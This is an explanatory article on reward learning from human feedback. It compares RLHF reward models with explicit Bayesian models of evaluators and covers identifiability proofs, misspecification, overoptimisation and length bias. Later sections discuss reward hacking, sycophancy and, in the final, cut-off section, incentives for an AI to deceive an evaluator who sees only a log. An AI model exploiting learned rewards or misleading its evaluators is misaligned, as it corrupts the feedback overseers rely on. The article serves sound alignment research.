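# Why learned reward models behave differently from explicit likelihood models of human feedback

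## Two ways to turn human feedback into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. Training adjusts the system to increase a number, called the reward, that scores what it does. The reward is easy to write down for chess, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good short story. Researchers therefore try to infer the reward from what people do, such as which of two answers they pick, how they rate a reply, or when they reach for a robot's off switch. The person whose responses serve as feedback is called the evaluator.

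The two main ways to turn human feedback into a reward are learned reward models and explicit likelihood models. A learned reward model is a neural network, trained end to end on human comparisons, that scores each piece of behaviour. A further round of training then teaches the system to behave in ways that score higher. An explicit likelihood model specifies how likely an evaluator would be to give each response if she had a particular goal. The method then infers her goal from her actual responses. Companies have trained chat assistants with the first method since 2022, while the second has been used mostly in robotics and cognitive science. The two methods often rest on the same equation, but the resulting systems differ in which accidental patterns they pick up from the data, how they handle unfamiliar feedback, and whether they record how much uncertainty the data leaves.

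### From comparisons to a trained policy

The learned route is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, practised the task and produced video clips one or two seconds long. A contractor watched two clips and picked the better one, or called them equal, in about three to five seconds. A neural network fitted a score to all the answers so far, and the policy trained against that score. The network saves labour because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch. With the network, evaluators judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated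 robot a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward formula.

The scheme carries over to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one pair from a public dataset, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. To build the reward model, the developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The new layer's input is a summary of the prompt and answer, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and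 12,288 in GPT-3. Training on the comparisons then adjusts the whole network.

In the last stage the policy trains to maximise

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the learned score, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The weight τ is the KL coefficient (many papers write it as β, a letter with another job below). The penalty is there because r only imitates the evaluator's judgement, and imitates it best on answers like those in the data. A policy free to wander will come upon answers that score well and are bad. Overoptimisation is the name for this: the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls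 or falls.

### Where preference-trained reward models remain in 2026

RLHF is no longer the main source of reward in training language models. A program can grade many answers automatically. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a script can check the sum of all primes below 20 by looking for 77, but someone has to judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and complete, because there is no answer key. For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one at a time. Rubrics extend training to tasks a script can't check, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend heavily on the quality of the grader.

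Nathan Lambert, who has been writing a textbook on RLHF, said in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that reward models still exist but are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning, and that some human preference data is probably still used. He was partly guessing, since the leading companies publish little about their recipes. The technical reports of openly released models fit his description. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage uses checkable rewards, and a separate RLHF stage follows for instruction-following and general interaction quality. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers collected new preference data to train an "alignment teacher", a specialist in chat, primarily by RLHF.

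The reward model in these pipelines has often changed form, and may now be generative, meaning a language model that writes out a comparison before it scores. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Such a model can still be trained in much the same way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains its generative reward model on preference pairs with a loss similar to the usual one. Rubrics can also be learned from preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it on pairwise preferences. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards with two kinds of reward model, on the grounds that each covers weaknesses of the others.

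Plain single-number reward models are also still used for tasks where quality is hard to check and hard to break down into a list of criteria. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use one that scores counselling replies, trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and another that scores short stories. They argue for keeping such models because a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and they cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly even when they rate answers with a shared, calibrated rubric. They also treat reward models as easy to exploit, and most of their paper is about limiting the damage.

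### Writing down how a person chooses

The explicit route asks for more decisions in advance. The modeller fixes a set of candidate rewards and gives each a prior probability. She then states how likely each possible response would be if a given candidate were the true reward. Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(r | response) ∝ P(response | r, β) · P(r)

A candidate reward gains probability if the person's actual response was likely under it, and loses probability otherwise. The result is a posterior, which assigns a probability to every reward in the set.

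The usual statement about the evaluator is that she is Boltzmann-rational, choosing option c from a set of options with probability

P(c | r, β) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ she had. The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets how closely her choices follow the reward. At 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 an option one unit better than its only rival wins 73% of the time, at β = 3 it wins 95%, and for very large β she almost never errs.

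*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. If a modeller knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This justifies the formula as a default when nothing more is known about how the person chooses, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

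Jeon and colleagues argue that one formula can interpret very different kinds of behaviour, once the modeller specifies which options the person had and what each would have led to. For example, someone who can press a robot's off switch has two options. Pressing it leaves the robot standing where it stopped, and leaving it alone lets the robot do whatever it was about to do. If she presses it, that is evidence that the planned behaviour had a lower reward than stopping. A thumbs-down can be interpreted as a comparison between what the robot did and what she had expected. Even a clean carpet next to a paved path is evidence, because people who did not mind dirtying it would have walked across. Jeon and colleagues call all of these reward-rational choices. They acknowledge that some feedback will not fit the formula, and warn that a wrong model of the person can leave a robot with a worse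 reward than one a designer would have written by hand.

### One equation, with β fixed at 1

With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

which is the Bradley-Terry model. Set β to 1 and this is exactly the expression that Liu and colleagues give for the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another. The standard training loss takes the negative logarithm of that probability for each choice in the data and adds the results up:

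loss = −Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))) ]

Lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the choices people made, so the ordinary reward model is a maximum-likelihood fit of a Boltzmann-rational evaluator with β = 1. Jeon and colleagues likewise describe deep reward learning as computing only the best-fitting reward, because the full update is often intractable. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the same equation differently. They assume that an annotator assigns each response a utility, that random noise is added to it, and that she picks the response with the higher result. The spread of the noise corresponds to 1/β, and they set it to 1 "for simplicity".

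The equation is much older than either use. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons, and Duncan Luce developed the rule for larger sets of options in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Elo ratings in chess use a related formula, in which a difference in points predicts the chance of a win. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used the Boltzmann form for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and, as Jeon and colleagues point out, carries out the full belief update. Ten years later, Christiano and colleagues used the same likelihood but represented the reward with a deep network, which they fitted to the data instead of carrying out the full update.

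Comparisons determine the product of β and the reward gap, but not either one separately. If an evaluator sees answers A and B ten times and picks A eight times, the best fit sets P(A over B) to 0.8, so β times the reward gap equals ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. Someone who cares a great deal about the difference but slips often will therefore give the same answers as someone who cares half as much and is twice as consistent. Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to every score changes no gap.

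Bayes' rule uses the same ten answers to give a probability for each possible gap. With β fixed at 1 and equal priors on four possible gaps (0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.77), the posterior probabilities are 7, 31, 47 and 15 per cent. Reward-model training returns only one gap, 1.39.

The reward's arbitrary scale affects the next stage of the pipeline. If the evaluator's β is 2, the network's scores are twice the true reward, so a KL coefficient of τ restrains the policy only as much as τ/2 would on the true scale. Developers who tune τ by trial and error correct for that factor without noticing, as long as the same β applies to all the data.

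No single reward can fit some preference data, whatever the value of β. Dong and colleagues use the example of a pool of annotators that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Each preference requires a reward gap of ln 2, but the three gaps (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero. Neither a larger network nor a posterior over single rewards solves this, but a model with a separate reward for each annotator might.

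### Four places where the approaches part

Both approaches use the same equation, so any difference in their behaviour must come from something else. There are four possible sources, and a designer can change each independently.

One difference is the class of reward functions that the fit can choose from. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot crossing a small grid with a rug in it, where a reward consists of three weights, for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the evaluator makes no errors, every comparison rules out the candidates on one side of a plane, and a few answers narrow the set quickly. A large network can represent almost any scoring of text, so its class is much more likely to contain the true reward, along with a vast number of others that fit the same data. Christiano and colleagues describe a system similar to their own,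 built by Wilson and others in 2012, that asked for almost the same comparisons but described behaviour through hand-coded features and fitted the reward by Bayesian inference. Its test feedback was synthetic, drawn from the model that the inference assumed, so the experiments could not show how well it would work with human feedback. An intermediate option is to freeze a language model's features and train only the final layer, which makes the reward model an ordinary logistic regression, though one with thousands of features that nobody chose by hand.

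The reward's input is a separate choice. A chat reward model scores the prompt and the answer, which are the text the annotator saw. The Atari reward network scored the last four screens. An explicit model can instead attach the reward to the state of the world (whether the code runs, whether the robot arrived) and use the likelihood to describe what the evaluator could see. This choice limits what any fitted reward can express. Dong and colleagues point out that two answers with the same internal representation must receive the same score, whatever annotators think of them. Rubric graders that learn from preferences are a hybrid in this respect, since they score answers using criteria that a person can read.

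The two approaches also differ in whether they produce a point estimate or a posterior. A point estimate is a single best-fitting reward, and the policy trains against it as though it were correct. A posterior lets the system weigh several possible rewards, act cautiously where they disagree, or ask for more feedback. Ensembles and Bayesian reward models are hybrids of the two approaches. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different resamplings of the comparisons, averaged their scores, and sent evaluators the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They called this disagreement a crude approximation to uncertainty, and choosing pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks.

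The last candidate is whether the evaluator's errors have a separate term. In the standard loss they don't, and the only noise is what the formula already contains. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that this loss corresponds to a Bradley-Terry teacher and that the learner has no information about the type or degree of the teacher's irrationality. The 2017 system, however, did include an error term. It assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people slip at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. With this term, eight wins in ten imply a reward gap of ln 5, or 1.61, compared with 1.39 under the plain formula. Nineteen wins in twenty imply an infinite gap, because random slips already account for the one loss. The reward inferred from the same answers therefore depends on how the modeller thinks people make mistakes.

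Separate terms matter more when several people give feedback. If two annotators each compare A with B fifty times, and one picks A 90% of the time and the other 70%, pooling their answers gives 80% for A and again a reward gap of 1.39. A model with one shared reward and a separate β for each person would fit the difference as one of consistency. The first annotator's β would be about 2.6 times the second's, and her answers would get more weight on other questions. That explanation could be wrong, because the second annotator may just like A less.

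In slides for the talk *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan calls β a "hacky hyperparameter" and then has the robot estimate it together with the reward. If a person looks wildly irrational under every reward in the set, the estimate of β drops, which Dragan advises treating as a reason to doubt the model. This check requires a limited set of rewards, because a network flexible enough to explain any pattern of choices will rarely make anyone look irrational.

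Every error term assumes that an annotator's response can be wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers' own judgement, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide how a system behaves. The assumption makes sense for the first two, who can be wrong about things like what the designers would have said or whether a claim is true. But if a developer asks a representative panel which answer it prefers and treats the reply as a decision, a modeller who "corrects" the reply is overruling the panel. In much real annotation, it is unclear which role the annotators have.

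### Accuracy or length

The question about the South African president illustrates the four differences. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also much longer than the other. Suppose the accurate answer were the longer one in every pair in a dataset, and consider two candidate rewards, one that gives a point for accuracy and one that gives a point for being longer. Both rewards score the accurate answer one point higher in every pair, so they assign the same probability to every choice the evaluator could make. With equal priors, the posterior stays at 50:50 no matter how many comparisons are collected. Length may well be a spurious feature, a property that goes with good behaviour in the data without being what makes it good, but we can't tell from these data.

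Training a network on the same comparisons still produces a score. Suppose its last layer receives one feature for accuracy and one for length, and the length feature is twice as strong. Both weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences, one to two, so length ends with twice the weight on a feature that is twice as strong, and accounts for four fifths of the gap between the answers in each pair. That split results from how the features are encoded, not from the comparisons. In a full network, the features also change during training, which makes the split harder to predict. The output is still one number per answer, which doesn't show that other splits fit the comparisons equally well.

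The two methods disagree on an out-of-distribution pair, meaning one unlike the data, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The network scores the long wrong answer higher, by three fifths of the margin it gave the better answers in training. The two answers tie under the posterior, and a designer can use such a tie as a signal to ask the evaluator. If she picks the short correct answer, that one reply raises the probability of the accuracy reward from 50% to 73% at β = 1, or to 88% at β = 2.

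The example favours the explicit model because the modeller included both rewards in the set. If the modeller had listed length and left out accuracy, the posterior would have put all its probability on length. This is misspecification, where the true reward lies outside the set the model can consider. A developer using a network can look for a similar problem by training it several times from different starting points and checking whether the scores disagree on the odd pair. The scores may still agree, because networks that share an encoding in which length is the more prominent feature can all rely on length.

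## Proofs about undetermined rewards and wrong models of the evaluator

When accuracy and length always go together in the data, no number of comparisons can separate their effects on the evaluator's choices. Several groups have proved more general versions of this point. Some of their theorems assume an evaluator who chooses exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, and others cover evaluators who deviate from it.

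### What perfect comparisons determine

Suppose an evaluator really is Boltzmann-rational, the modeller knows her β, and she compares every possible pair of behaviours often enough for the modeller to learn her exact choice probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what stays unknown even then. In the paper, a behaviour is a sequence of steps that each earn a reward, and its return is the sum of these rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by a discount factor γ. The paper proves that comparisons of complete sequences determine every return up to one shared constant.

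The comparisons do not determine how a return divides among the steps. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and we add 99 to the reward when a robot enters a corridor and subtract 100 on the next step, when it leaves. Discounted by one step, the 100 counts as 99, so the two changes cancel. Changes of this kind, called potential shaping, never alter which policy is better, so the robot's best behaviour is the same under either reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is only a problem if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in use.

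A chat reward model gives a whole answer one score, so the score doesn't have to be divided among parts of the answer. But annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, nothing in the data determines whether the best poem should outscore the worst program. For a fixed list of items, the classical condition for finite best-fitting scores that are unique up to a shared constant is that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that never loses has no finite best-fitting score.

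An evaluator who never made mistakes would reveal less about her preferences than a Boltzmann-rational one. If the error-free evaluator picks A over B and B over C, the modeller learns the order but not the size of the gaps, and so can't tell whether she would rather have B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator errs less often when the gap is larger, so the modeller can infer the gaps from her error rate. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, because if her errors have some other source, their rate measures something other than the gaps.

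Demonstrations determine the reward less fully than comparisons do. Suppose a button leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A person's willingness to press it depends on the average reward, which is 1 if both outcomes are worth 1, and also 1 if X is worth 11 and Y is worth −9. If the button is moved to a place where X happens only 10% of the time, pressing it is still worth 1 under the first reward but −7 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the new environment works differently in enough situations, a reward learned from such behaviour can take essentially any values there. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the outcome as well as the action. An evaluator who compared X with Y directly would resolve this particular ambiguity.

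### Low error on the data and a bad policy

Real comparisons cover a small part of what a policy could do. A reward model's average error counts each mistake in proportion to how common the answer is in the data, whereas policy training looks for answers with high scores, however rare they were. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

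so a rare answer can become a common one if its score is high enough.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries. The bad answer's true reward is −1 and every other answer's is 0. The learned model scores everything correctly except the bad answer, which gets +1. Its average error over the starting model's answers is only 0.0002. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not containing the bad answer, so the evaluators probably never had a chance to correct the score. With τ at 0.2, the trained policy gives the bad answer 1.5% of the time. At 0.1 it does so 69% of the time, and at 0.05 almost always.

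Only an extremely tight limit on the average error would rule this out. To keep the bad answer below 1% at τ = 0.1, the starting model must give it less than about once in two million answers, and this requirement gets exponentially stricter as τ falls. No realistic set of comparisons would include answers that rare.

Any method that keeps a single best-fitting reward, not just a neural network, can assign a high reward to behaviour nobody evaluated. A posterior that gave +1 and −1 equal probability would give the bad answer an average reward of 0, so the policy would have no incentive to produce it. This protection works only if the posterior is wide for the behaviour nobody evaluated.

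Simulations show the same general pattern. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, training on an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowers true performance. The paper derives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline, and a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, reports that learned rewards that worked for the policy trained alongside them can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. One plausible reason is that the new policy tries things the old one had already stopped doing when evaluators were judging it.

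### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from biases

So far the evaluator has followed the assumed formula. The explicit approach is attractive partly because a modeller can replace that formula with a better description of how people make mistakes. Could she also learn how they make mistakes from their behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer a person's reward from her behaviour without further assumptions, even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. The observer has to split the behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. Any reward fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person could be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does at each moment, want nothing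 and act from habit, or want the opposite of everything she does and always pick the worst option. Whatever policy an AI system adopts on this evidence, some reward that fits the behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst case possible.

The standard remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. All three absurd explanations count as simple by this measure, because a short program can construct each one from the behaviour. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward also adds only a few characters to the program that describes them, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

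They argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because real biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to include that sort of detail. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but that would just move the assumption into the language. They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which observation can't supply.

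Explicit likelihood models and reward-model training both already assume that people pick what they prefer more often than not. Choices depend only on β times the reward, so a reward r with β = 1 predicts the same choices as −r with β = −1. Explicit models rule out the second possibility by requiring β to be positive, and reward-model training does so by fixing β at 1. This assumption is reasonable when an annotator has been asked directly which answer is better. The impossibility result therefore doesn't count against explicit models as people normally use them, but it does when a modeller loosens the assumptions to learn the biases and the goals from the same data.

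Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, made a related argument in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. In his "easy goal inference problem", a system has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considered even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes along with everything else, so greater accuracy, the usual goal in machine learning, isn't enough. Only a model of her errors specifies what an assistant should do differently from her, so he calls it "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city.

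For pairwise comparisons, Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a version of the problem that one can write in a line. Let the log odds of choosing A over B, ln(P(A) / P(B)), be

default + β · (r(A) − r(B))

where the default is a pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with its merits, and β can differ from pair to pair because some differences are easy to miss. If both can take any value, every possible reward fits the data. If the modeller rules out defaults and lets only β vary, the majority choices fix the order of the answers but not the sizes of the gaps. Xing points out that neither a larger network nor a Bayesian prior nor more comparisons of the same kind can recover the reward by itself.

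Even a modest addition to the error model can leave its parameters undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each answer its own average utility and spread, where the spread represents disagreement among annotators. Doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. The remedy is to measure how likely each answer's utility is to exceed two fixed thresholds. The model assumes that utilities are normally distributed, so if an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its average and spread must both be 1.

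### How much a wrong model can cost

Since no model of an evaluator will ever be perfect, the practical hope is that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one theorem against this hope and one in its favour. They represent the reward as a list of parameters and infer the values that make the observed actions most likely. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed behaviour.

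Their negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any KL divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every situation and under every reward, but for whom the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

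The construction adds narrow spikes to the probability density of a person's actions. Suppose actions lie between 0 and 1, and that under one particular reward the person is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action inside a window a trillionth wide. She still chooses an action in that window only about once in a thousand times, and the KL divergence is roughly 0.02. But if the single observed action falls in the window, it is overwhelming evidence for that reward, and a modeller who doesn't know about the spike will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, because the spikes have to fall exactly on the actions that ended up in the dataset.

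The positive theorem rules out spikes. With θ* for the true parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, it gives

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) · average of KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

where the average on the left is over datasets and the one on the right is over the situations the person actually gets into, with the reward set to the true one. The theorem assumes that a unique reward fits the data best, and that both the true and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the parameters. The latter means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, bends downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The evidence then has a single peak and no flat stretches. Halving the error of the human model halves the bound on the reward error.

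The guarantee is weakest where evaluators are nearly unanimous, because the bend is small there. For a single comparison whose only parameter is the reward gap, the bend equals P(A) · P(B), which is 0.25 when the choice is even, about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. Since c has to hold for every reward under consideration, the multiplier 2/c is at least 8, and it rises to about 40 if some rewards predict 95% majorities and about 200 if some predict 99%.

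Hong and colleagues found ordinary navigation examples that violate log-concavity, but reward error still fell as model error fell in their simulations and in a test based on ten people's play of a lunar-landing game. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold, that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. For example, doubling a reward moves it far away without changing which behavior is optimal. A very small reward and its negative are close together, even though they favor opposite behavior.

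In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study which conclusions still hold when the model of the person is wrong. Their results for the Boltzmann model assume that the person has some chance of taking every available action.

| How the person differs from the assumed Boltzmann model | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Only the value of β is wrong | The ranking of all policies |
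| She follows another rule, but the best actions are always the likeliest | Which policies are optimal |
| In some situations the best actions are not the likeliest | No guarantee |
| She discounts the future at another rate, or the modeller has the wrong account of what actions lead to | No guarantee |

The first two rows are fairly reassuring. A modeller can be quite wrong about the shape of someone's errors and still recover the best policy, provided the errors never make a worse action the most common one, which a systematic bias can do.

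The problem in the last row is more serious than it looks. Skalse and Abate later measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. They showed that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The corridor example shows why. A reward of 99 and a penalty of 100 one step later cancel at a discount factor of 0.99, so a modeller who assumes 0.99 can add both to the inferred reward, even multiplied by a million, without affecting the fit. If the person's true discount factor is 0.98, each trip through the corridor has a net value of 1, or of a million with the multiplier, and the best policy under the inferred reward may be to walk through corridors repeatedly.

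This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who proved that a small mistake in the discount factor leads to a small divergence in behaviour, and hence to a small reward error, but the two papers allow different rewards. In Hong and colleagues' grid tasks, the only unknown was the value of reaching a goal, so there could be no rewards in corridors. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, and they acknowledge that a restricted set might avoid some of their negative results if it still contains the true reward. So an explicit model's short list of features, though it seems limiting, can also keep a slightly wrong model of the person from doing much harm. None of this affects a chat reward model that gives each answer one score, since it has no discount factor.

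The modeller can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper packet, which holds more peanuts, infers that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

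### A confident mistake about length

Suppose two answers are equally good and evaluators pick the longer one 70% of the time. A model with no term for length can fit this rate only by assigning the longer answer a higher reward. With β = 1, the inferred reward gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, even though the true gap is 0.

More data make the mistaken estimate look more certain. Its standard error is 1 / √(n · 0.7 · 0.3), or about 0.22 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. The estimate is then almost 40 standard errors from zero. A posterior over the gap narrows in the same way, so keeping a distribution instead of a point estimate doesn't help. Several networks trained on the same comparisons would also tend to agree on 0.85. Policy training then magnifies the error. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained policy gives the longer one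 99.98% of the time.

The bound of Hong and colleagues holds in this example but still allows a large error. For gaps between 0 and 0.85, the constant c is about 0.13, and the KL divergence between a 70:30 split and the 50:50 split that the model predicts for equal answers is 0.08. The squared error can therefore be at most about 1.26, and here it is 0.72. Neither number shrinks with more comparisons, because more data reduce sampling noise but do not correct the model.

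Adding a length term only partly fixes this. The log odds of picking the longer answer become g + b, where g is the true gap in quality and b is the effect of length, but the comparisons determine only the sum. If the modeller starts with independent normal priors on g and b, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, her estimate of g settles at 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.71 that no further comparisons will reduce. This is some improvement, since the model now represents the uncertainty. If she instead starts out fairly sure that length has little effect, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for b, her estimate of g settles at 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so she is again confident in a wrong estimate.

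The modeller needs other data or a stronger assumption to separate the two. She could pad some answers with filler and ask evaluators to compare each with its original. If they choose the padded version 70% of the time, b is 0.85 and g must be about 0. This assumes that filler adds nothing of value and that it sways evaluators as much as ordinary length does. But evaluators might like longer answers because they contain more detail. In that case 0.85 is the right gap, and it would be wrong to subtract it.

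Xing shows that if a consistent preference for a format or length gives each answer its own fixed bonus, a single score can fit the evaluators' choices exactly, so checking the model's fit won't reveal the problem. The fitted reward is the true reward (times β) plus the bonus. It ranks a pair wrongly whenever the worse answer's extra bonus outweighs the difference in quality. If the shorter answer were better by 0.5, evaluators with this length bias would still pick the longer one 59% of the time.

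### How close real evaluators come to the assumptions

A proof can show that a failure is possible, or that certain conditions are enough to prevent it. How often real evaluators meet those conditions has to be measured, and some violations are easier to detect than others.

A Bradley-Terry fit can rank answers wrongly when evaluators notice some differences more easily than others. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators find the difference between B and C obvious and the others hard to see, so they pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but the fit ranks B above A. When each pair comes up equally often, the fit orders answers by their total wins, and B beats C so often that its total exceeds A's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar reversal with four answers,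 in which the preferences favour one group on average but the best-fitting reward gives that group the lower average score.

A sign of uneven attention is that the log odds don't add up across pairs, as with the annotators who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Here, the log odds of A over B and of B over C sum to 2.4, but the log odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing looked for such discrepancies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. These discrepancies made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. That is enough to reject the hypothesis that a single score per model generated the votes (p = 0.008), although the best single score loses very little accuracy. The evidence is weaker if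 ties count as half a win for each model. Uneven attention is also only one possible cause, since the votes pool many people and many kinds of prompt.

The bound of Hong and colleagues is harder to check. Its KL term compares the assumed behaviour with what the person does given her true reward, which nobody knows. Researchers can measure this term only in tasks where they set the right answer themselves. Xing analysed one such task, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The coefficient corresponding to β varied sixfold across people, from 0.45 to 2.70. People also took longer over closer calls, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gives almost no information about the size of the difference, so response times could help distinguish a true tie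 from a large difference that the evaluator failed to see. Judging the tilt of a bar is much simpler than judging an essay, and it is not yet known whether response times are usable for essays.

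## Proofs about incentives to mislead the evaluator

So far the evaluator has seen everything she was judging, but people who rate AI systems often see only part of the work. An assistant that edits files and searches the web may take hundreds of steps, and the evaluator may read only a log or a summary. If training maximises her predicted approval, it rewards the assistant for how the work looks, and making work look good can be easier than doing it well. The incentive changes if the assistant treats her approval as evidence about a hidden reward, because approval based on a false impression is weak evidence of what she wants. The proofs below give conditions under which this works, most of which concern how accurately the assistant models the evaluator.

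### The return that ordinary training learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, separate what happened from what the evaluator saw. Let s be everything that happened while the policy worked, G(s) its true return, and o the record the evaluator sees, such as a log. From o she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that could lie behind the record. She values the record at the average return under that belief:

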